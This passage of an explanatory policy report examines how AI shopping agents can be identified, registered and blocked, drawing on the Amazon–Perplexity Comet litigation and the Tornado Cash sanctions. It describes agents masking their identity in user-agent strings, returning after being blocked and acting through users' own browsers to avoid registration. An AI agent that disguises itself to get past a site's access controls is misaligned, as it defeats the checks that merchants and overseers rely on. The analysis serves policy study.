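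Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against dangerous agents (MLex (2026)). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Ten days later Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Shoppers saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions they had agreed to. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of misleading the appeals court. Both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

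The case is still open. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December she had trimmed the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). These claims could matter a good deal because the August ruling depended on the user's own browser contacting Amazon. It would not protect Perplexity if the company's own servers do so when the customer is on a phone.

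### How a shop can recognise an agent

A shop has three main ways to find out what it is dealing with.

| Method | What the shop learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | What the program claims to be | Whether the claim is true |
| Signed request | Which company's key signed the request | Whom the agent is acting for, and whether the company is honest |
| Credential | Who answers for the agent, according to an issuer | Whether the issuer checked properly |

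A program can declare any name in its user-agent string, the text it sends to identify itself to a site. Browser makers have long copied parts of one another's strings, because sites often switch off features for browsers they don't recognise. Educated Guesswork notes that Chrome's string includes "Mozilla" and "Safari". Comet's behaviour was therefore less unusual than Amazon's complaint suggests, though Chrome's string also names Chrome.

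An agent can also lose access by identifying itself. Before Comet came out, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in the Amazon store. If the Assistant had identified itself in its user-agent string, Amazon could have blocked it at once.

Signatures are much harder to fake. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, lets the company behind an agent sign its web requests with a private key. Shops check the signature with the matching public key, which the company publishes on its website. A2A's signed Agent Cards work in a similar way, but the signature covers a general description of the agent rather than a particular request.

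A credential links an agent to a responsible person. An issuer, such as a government office or a private registrar, checks who owns the agent and signs a statement of ownership. The statement can also set limits on what the agent may do.

Suppose the furniture maker's agent uses both and orders €18,000 of oak. The timber merchant's server could check the order as follows.

1. The server reads the agent company's web address in the request and fetches its public key, unless it already has a copy.
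2. It uses the key to check the signature. If the check fails, someone without the private key wrote the request or changed a signed part of it.
3. It checks the time of signing and a number that the agent may use only once. Otherwise a thief could copy a genuine order and send it again.
4. It checks the credential in the same way, using the issuer's public key, and asks whether the issuer has since revoked it.
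5. It confirms that the credential belongs to the agent that signed the order, because a credential on its own can be copied.
6. It compares the order with the credential's limits. If the credential requires a manager's signature above €5,000, the server refuses the order until the manager signs.

The second step protects only the parts of the message that the signature covers. If the signature covers the merchant's web address but not the order itself, an attacker could change four cubic metres to forty and the signature would still be valid. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026) therefore proposes tying each request to its sender, its recipient, the time, a one-time number and a "hash" of the contents, a short code that changes if the contents do.

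This check would work even if the agent ran an open-weight model in the furniture maker's own office, where no platform could enforce the limit. It would not catch an order split among different merchants.

The check also doesn't help with unsigned requests. People's browsers don't normally sign requests, so a merchant that refused all unsigned ones would turn away nearly all its human customers. It could require signatures on a separate interface for agents, such as its MCP server, but that wouldn't affect an agent like Comet that uses the ordinary website.

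### Letting only registered agents trade

Registration proposals would make identification a condition of doing business. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues describe three tools for tracing an agent's actions to those responsible. Identity binding links an agent to a legally recognised person or company, certification backs up claims about how the agent behaves, and an agent ID is an identifier to which others can attach this information. Tomašev and colleagues consider going further, with a ban on dealing with unregistered agents.

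If identification is voluntary, the timber merchant weighs the risk of dealing with an unknown agent against a sale of €18,000. If the law forbids the sale, the merchant also risks a penalty, as does every competitor who might have taken the order instead.

Xu, who works at a Chinese government-backed research institute, proposes a registration system in which "registrars" check an applicant's evidence and a central "Root" service decides whether to accept the agent and signs the record. Separate directories list accepted agents, but each directory needs permission for the fields it covers, so a directory of factory agents couldn't automatically list medical ones. A committee can decide which registrars and directories may take part, with its decisions recorded on a blockchain. The system has a prototype and a public pilot, which is some evidence that the design can work, but not that shops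 would use it.

Moving enforcement from a few operators to many counterparties could reach every agent that wants to buy from a law-abiding shop, including those that don't run on a platform. But control becomes patchier, because each merchant sees only the orders an agent places with it.

Agent registration still leaves power with a few organisations, because somebody has to issue the credentials. An issuer could shut an agent out of thousands of shops at once by revoking its credential, much as Anthropic shut out every user of Fable 5 in June. Anyone who wants to stop an agent would then go to its issuer.

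Having several issuers would limit this power but make it easier for a refused agent to get a credential from another issuer. Suppose a merchant accepts credentials from ten issuers, and each fails to spot a false identity 2% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a fraudster who applies to all ten gets at least one credential is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Issuers could reduce the risk by sharing the names of rejected applicants, though a fraudster can change names between applications.

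The law would also need a workable definition of an agent. PPC Land reports that, according to Amazon's complaint, Perplexity's chief business officer told Amazon that Comet wasn't "agentic". The appeals court treated Comet's Assistant as the customer's tool. A merchant who sold goods to a customer using a browser like Comet could reasonably say that it had dealt with a registered person, or with no agent at all.

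### Agents in the user's own browser

An agent can avoid registration by acting through its user's browser and account, as Comet does. To the merchant, it looks like a known customer logging in, choosing a product and paying with the usual card.

One possible reply is that the account already identifies somebody. If an order turns out to be fraudulent, the merchant has a name, a delivery address and a payment record, so a separate register of agents would add little. This argument fails when the account itself is false, and a fraudster with a capable agent could open many false accounts. Shops that want to keep such agents out therefore have to check the people who open accounts.

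Shops can also try to recognise agents by their behaviour. Amazon says that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, but Amazon still blocked it within days of seeing it in the store. By Amazon's account, however, Comet was back within a day of the August 2025 block, and Amazon had to start again. If Amazon struggles to keep up, a timber merchant with a small website has little chance of doing so alone.

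Agents can also be checked at payment. A bank can ask the customer to approve a purchase on a phone, which interrupts an agent that controls only the browser. This protects customers from agents that spend without permission, but it won't stop purchases the customer wants the agent to make, since the customer will approve them.

### Counterparties that accept anyone

Perplexity told Amazon's customers that easier shopping "means more transactions and happier customers". Many smaller shops might agree, and would welcome the agents that Amazon turns away. If 95 of 100 timber merchants refused unregistered agents, the furniture maker's agent could still find one of the other five in a few minutes. Those five would gain sales that the others turned down.

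A legal ban would reduce the temptation to sell to unregistered agents, but it would be hard to enforce on merchants abroad. Governments could instead make payment companies responsible, since they could drop merchants that sell to such agents. Finance already works this way to some extent. This approach would again rely on a small group of companies to enforce limits on agents, though they would see only the payments that pass through them.

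How much a lax counterparty matters depends on the harm. An agent that needs timber can buy it from any seller. A fraudster with a forged invoice for the furniture maker has to deceive that firm and its bank, and a careless bank elsewhere doesn't help. Counterparties can therefore protect themselves reasonably well without everyone else's cooperation, but they are much less likely to protect outsiders. The merchant who receives four orders of €4,500 loses nothing if the furniture maker's manager never signs, so it has no reason of its own to add them up.

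### Trade among unregistered agents

Unregistered agents could also bypass the shops and trade code, data or computing time with one another, paying in a digital currency that requires no bank.

Such a market would in one sense be what the designers of a sandbox economy want, since a crash inside it would do little damage outside. Its members would eventually need something from the human economy, such as electricity, a server, or ordinary money for their owners, and a registered counterparty could then refuse to deal with them. But Tomašev and colleagues note that isolation depends partly on how much of all economic activity takes place inside the sandbox. If a large part of the economy moved into the unregistered market, people outside would depend on it and would lose a lot by refusing to deal with it.

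The more serious difficulty is that some harm doesn't require the victim to make a deal. An unregistered agent could buy stolen passwords from another and use them to break into the furniture maker's accounts. The organisations that Vapor Panda attacked in October had never agreed to do business with it. Registration could stop an attacker from buying supplies from honest firms, but victims would still have to rely on their own security.

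### Keeping out rivals

Large platforms could use registration to exclude competitors. Amazon has its own shopping agents, including Rufus, which recommends products and manages customers' carts. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon was trying to stifle competition and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

Amazon has a clear commercial motive for keeping agents out. Many Amazon searches show products that sellers have paid to promote first, and Educated Guesswork points out that an agent can skip them and rank products by what the user wants. The appeals judges thought that keeping Comet out would reduce consumer choice.

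In its public statement on Comet, Amazon makes a reasonable comparison to food delivery apps, which operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A shop may also have good grounds to distrust an agent that attackers can hijack. But Amazon, unlike most restaurants that turn down a delivery app, runs a rival service of its own.

Both motives fit Amazon's conduct. Amazon asked agents to identify themselves, which would help any shop investigate fraud. But it had refused to admit Perplexity's products even before Comet appeared, which suggests that identification alone would not have satisfied it. If the law required every agent to identify itself but let each shop refuse agents for any reason, Amazon could use the identification to block its competitors.

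Lawmakers could separate the two decisions. Independent issuers would decide which agents are eligible, and large platforms would have to accept any registered agent unless they could give a specific reason not to, such as a revoked credential or evidence of fraud. Tomašev and colleagues' idea that any registered agent could deal with any other is a step toward this. The rule would make it harder to exclude rivals but would also make refusal slower. Amazon could block Muse in an evening because it didn't have to justify the decision first.

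## A financial service with no operator: Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency "mixer", a service that hides where money came from. Since 2020, nobody has been able to change or switch off the programs that do the mixing. The service has no institution at its core that a government can license and punish, although comparisons between AI agents and finance usually assume that every financial service has one. The US government sanctioned it anyway in 2022, and two groups of researchers measured what happened next.

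### How the mixer works

Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, moves between numbered accounts on a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. Anyone who learns who owns an account can trace what that person has paid and received. Tornado Cash breaks this trail, and *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) describes how. For someone moving 100 ether, the steps are as follows.

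1. The user's computer generates a random secret and a code derived from it. The user sends the code and exactly 100 ether to a shared pool. Other pools take 0.1, 1 or 10 ether.
2. The pool is a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that runs automatically. It adds the code to its list of deposits. The secret never appears on the ledger.
3. Later, the user sends the pool a "zero-knowledge proof", which shows that the user knows the secret behind one of the deposits without revealing which one.
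4. The program checks the proof and pays 100 ether to a new account of the user's choice.

The new account also has to pay a network fee, and sending it money from the old account to cover the fee would link the two again. A middleman called a relayer can instead pay the fee and keep a small part of the withdrawal.

The more people deposit in a pool, the harder it is to match a withdrawal to its depositor. If 1,000 people have each put in 1 ether, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of picking the right one. A pool with only one deposit gives no protection, because any withdrawal must come from that deposit.

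Three developers, Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov, were among those who put the programs on Ethereum in 2019. At first they could alter the pools. They gave up that power in 2020 in a public procedure with more than 1,100 participants, according to the federal appeals ruling *Van Loon v. TREA* (5th Cir. 2024). Holders of a Tornado Cash token can vote on optional features, but they can't change the pools. Only a change to Ethereum could stop the pools.

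### From sanctions to delisting

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US sanctions, blacklisted Tornado Cash. Treasury's announcement, *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), put the amount laundered through the mixer since 2019 at more than $7 billion. The individual thefts it listed came to about $559 million, including $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. Treasury gave no breakdown of the rest, so the larger figure is weak evidence of how much of the mixer's business was criminal.

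The sanctions barred Americans, and anyone acting within the United States, from dealing with Tornado Cash. OFAC listed the website and 37 smart contracts, at least 20 of which nobody could change. In November 2022 it replaced that list with one covering 53 Ethereum addresses. People could still study the code, and users with money in the pools could apply for a licence to withdraw it.

Six users sued Treasury, including one who had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine's war effort without Russian hackers tracing the gift to him. A district court sided with Treasury in August 2023, but the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on 26 November 2024.

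The law behind the sanctions lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The appeals judges reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner must have some control over it and be able to exclude others. Nobody can do either with the pools. Treasury compared the pools to patents, which earn money for their holders. The judges answered that patents have owners, and that the fees some token holders received came through other contracts that people could still change. They also noted that the sanctions did not stop North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money.

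Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* notes that the court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that Treasury could sanction, and that its holding covered only the unchangeable contracts. The judges suggested that Congress might update the law.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to the court in Texas. It cited a review of the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raise, as quoted in Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. Treasury argued that this ended the lawsuit, but the plaintiffs still wanted a judgment, presumably because a voluntary delisting leaves Treasury free to reimpose the sanctions. Sanctions can still apply to a person where they can't apply to a program, and Semenov stayed on the list, according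 to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

### The case against Roman Storm

Prosecutors also pursued the developers. Dutch authorities arrested Pertsev in August 2022, and the US Attorney's Office in Manhattan announced charges against Storm and Semenov on 23 August 2023. Storm's trial ended in August 2025 with a split result (Protos, *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*).

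| Charge: conspiracy to | What prosecutors alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Launder money | Storm knowingly helped criminals hide over $1 billion in stolen cryptocurrency | Jury could not agree |
| Run an unlicensed money transmitting business | He helped operate a business that moved money without the licence it needed | Guilty |
| Violate sanctions | He kept Tornado Cash operating after August 2022 | Jury could not agree |

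In March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry the two undecided charges in October. Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him on all three charges. According to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*, she heard both sides in April but did not rule, which left him with one conviction, two open charges and $2 million bail.

The conviction puts Storm inside the financial perimeter, which covers activities that need a licence, even though the pools have no operator. His lawyers argue that upholding it would make publishing software a crime. Prosecutors say he did more than publish, because he maintained the service and profited from it. They have also tried to justify holding the trial in New York, partly on the grounds that Tornado Cash paid for a cloud service that used a Manhattan bank. The defence says those payments can't count as helping a conspiracy,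 but they show that Tornado Cash had ordinary suppliers even though nobody operated its pools.

### How far use fell

Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a New York Fed study, counted transactions on Ethereum from January 2020 to December 2023.

| Weekly average on Ethereum | Before the sanctions | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
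| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |

Cristodaro and colleagues report a steeper fall, of more than 90% within a month, on Ethereum and two other blockchains. For Ethereum, they measure the fall from an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week. That can't be the average for the whole period before the sanctions, because that rate from January 2020 would give over 500,000 deposits, while their own table lists about 202,000 from the launch to June 2025. They may have used a busy period as the baseline. The New York Fed's figure of 72% for all transactions is safer.

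The two studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking. Brownworth and colleagues found that every pool except the 100-ether one held more, on average, after the sanctions than before. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits in Cristodaro and colleagues' table gives roughly 148,000 ether still in the pools in June 2025, about three-quarters of the earlier high of 200,000 they report. Although far fewer people used the mixer, it still held a lot of money, so Brownworth and colleagues' account looks closer to the truth.

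Some of those who stayed moved large sums. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that 487 addresses deposited about 47,000 ether, then worth $62.6 million, between 9 August and 1 October 2022, an average of nearly $130,000 per address.

These figures don't measure how many of the remaining users were criminals. Sanctions apply mostly to Americans, and law-abiding Americans had the strongest reason to leave. Criminal use could have fallen by much less than the 72% drop in overall use, or by more if thieves worried that too few other users remained to hide them.

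Delisting brought little or no recovery, but Cristodaro and colleagues' data end only 90 days after it, when Storm was still awaiting trial. The researchers also had no similar unsanctioned mixer for comparison and couldn't see whether users had moved elsewhere. Activity on one rival mixer, which was nearly idle in July 2022, rose only slightly in August.

### Who cooperated

Most of the pressure worked at the edges of the system, where companies and people had something to lose.

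| Part of the system | Response to the sanctions |
|---|---|
| Main Tornado Cash websites | Went offline, which left users to reach the pools by other means, such as a command-line program |
| Cryptocurrency exchanges | Some blocked transactions involving the listed addresses |
| Wallet software | Major wallets disabled access or showed warnings |
| Firms that pass transactions to the network | Some refused to relay them |
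| Ethermine, a large mining group | Stopped processing deposits and withdrawals |
| Block builders, which bundle transactions for the ledger | Split, with some large ones dropping out after the August 2023 court ruling |
| Block proposers, which choose the next bundle | Split, with the two largest continuing to accept Tornado Cash transactions |

Cristodaro and colleagues think that wallets, infrastructure firms and the mixer's damaged reputation explain the collapse in use, but they did not measure these causes separately. Use fell almost as sharply on the two blockchains with weaker American ties as on the third. They suggest that the same wallet software serves all three blockchains, so one company's compliance check affects users on all of them.

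Refusal by block builders, deeper in the system, had much less effect. If builders responsible for a share *s* of blocks refuse a transaction, and blocks come from builders at random, the transaction waits for 1/(1 − *s*) blocks on average. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. With 90% refusing, the average wait is ten blocks, or two minutes. With 99% refusing it is 20 minutes, which is still short enough for a thief to wait. Brownworth and colleagues cite a study that found actual delays of seconds.

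Complete refusal was more realistic than this suggests, because Ethereum was quite concentrated. Twelve builders produced about 79% of blocks. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) reports that after August 2023 the two largest proposers got nearly all their blocks with Tornado Cash transactions from one company, Titan Builder. Such blocks paid proposers 15 to 23% less than others, so money apparently wasn't their reason for accepting them. Ethereum was designed to have no operators, but it had come to depend on a few companies that could have acted like operators by refusing these transactions, and some chose not to.

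### Pools and weights

An open-weight model resembles a Tornado Cash pool because its developer can't take it back, but most of the differences between the two make the model harder to contain.

| | Tornado Cash | An agent using an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs to run | Ethereum, and somebody willing to add the transaction | A computer with enough memory |
| If other users leave | Less privacy for those who stay | It works as well as before |
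| If someone copies it | The copy starts with an empty pool | The copy is as capable as the original |
| Public record | Every deposit and withdrawal | None |
| Owner | None for the pools | Often a developer, with rights under a licence |

The second row matters most for drawing a lesson from the 72% fall. Some users left out of fear, which made the mixer worse at hiding those who remained and gave them a reason to leave too. A model's usefulness doesn't depend in this way on how many others use it, so if sanctions scared away nine out of ten users of GLM-5.2, it would work just as well for the rest.

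A renamed copy of a model is useful on the first day, but a new mixer is nearly useless until strangers trust it with their money. In August 2022, Fortune's *US Treasury sanctions crypto mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) quoted a prediction that somebody would alter the mixer's code and release it under a new name, and that money would take some time to flow in. This delay protects the authorities a little.

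The last row supports the opposite conclusion. A government can sanction a company such as Moonshot AI, which has property and customers, and American hosts would have to stop dealing with it. The Fifth Circuit's objection would hardly apply to a developer that still owns rights in its model. But sanctions wouldn't remove copies that people already have, just as they didn't remove the pools.

Pressure on access points should work on agents roughly as it did on the mixer. Hosting companies, cloud providers and download sites are the equivalents of the websites and wallets, and most people would probably not go to much trouble to get around restrictions on them. But an agent on a laptop depends less on access points than a mixer user does, because the mixer needs a live network. A user who already has the weights can run the model offline, though the agent has to connect to something to act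 on the world.

Storm's case could also make developers more careful about what they run alongside their code, even if they are in no legal danger. The charges concerned a service that he maintained and profited from. A developer that publishes weights and then offers no hosting, updates or support would give prosecutors less basis for a case. The case could therefore discourage developers from offering those services, which would work against any aim of keeping somebody responsible.

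### Where the agent has to come back

Stolen ether buys little until someone exchanges it for ordinary money. The Fifth Circuit describes laundering as a step that North Korean hackers had to take before cashing out. A person who has avoided supervised institutions therefore needs one again when they turn to an exchange that deals in dollars or euros. The exchange can't tell which deposit a withdrawal from the pool belongs to. But the public ledger shows that the money came from the pool, and the exchange can refuse it for that reason alone.

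This test is blunt, because it catches the man who gave to Ukraine as well as the thief. It can also be slow, since a thief can leave money in the pool and wait for a more accommodating exchange. Neither study measured how much stolen money the thieves never managed to spend, so the case for this control rests more on argument than on evidence.

Some agents have an equally clear point of return to ordinary businesses. The furniture maker's agent buys oak, which a merchant has to deliver and somebody has to pay for. The fraudster who invents a timber supplier wants money, and the furniture maker will pay the fake invoice into an account that a bank agreed to open.

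For other work the return is partial or missing.

| What the agent produces | Where it has to come back | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Goods or money | Merchants, banks, exchanges | Any of them |
| Stolen data for sale | Only when the seller wants ordinary money | Exchanges and banks, after the theft |
| Stolen data for the thief's own use | Nowhere | Nobody |
| A working attack on known software | Nowhere | Nobody, though the target can defend itself |
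| Damage to a computer system | Nowhere, unless the attacker wants a ransom | Exchanges, if there is a ransom |

If Vapor Panda, the group behind the October attacks, wanted government documents for a state to read, the documents would be useful as soon as the group had them. The group would not need an exchange to benefit from them.

Even when an agent's owner does have to come back to a bank or other institution, its staff may see no sign that an agent was involved. The blockchain shows when ether has come from a mixer, but a forged invoice from an open-weight model looks like one a person typed, and the €18,000 that arrives in the fraudster's account looks like payment for oak. The bank can still refuse the money for ordinary reasons, such as a false identity or an unknown supplier, but it can't use the simpler rule of rejecting everything from one source, as exchanges did with Tornado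 Cash.

The timing differs too. By the time an exchange refuses stolen ether, the owner has already lost it, but the refusal makes the next theft less worthwhile. This deters only thieves who steal in order to spend. An agent set to wreck a rival's order book has done the damage before any bank or merchant hears of it.
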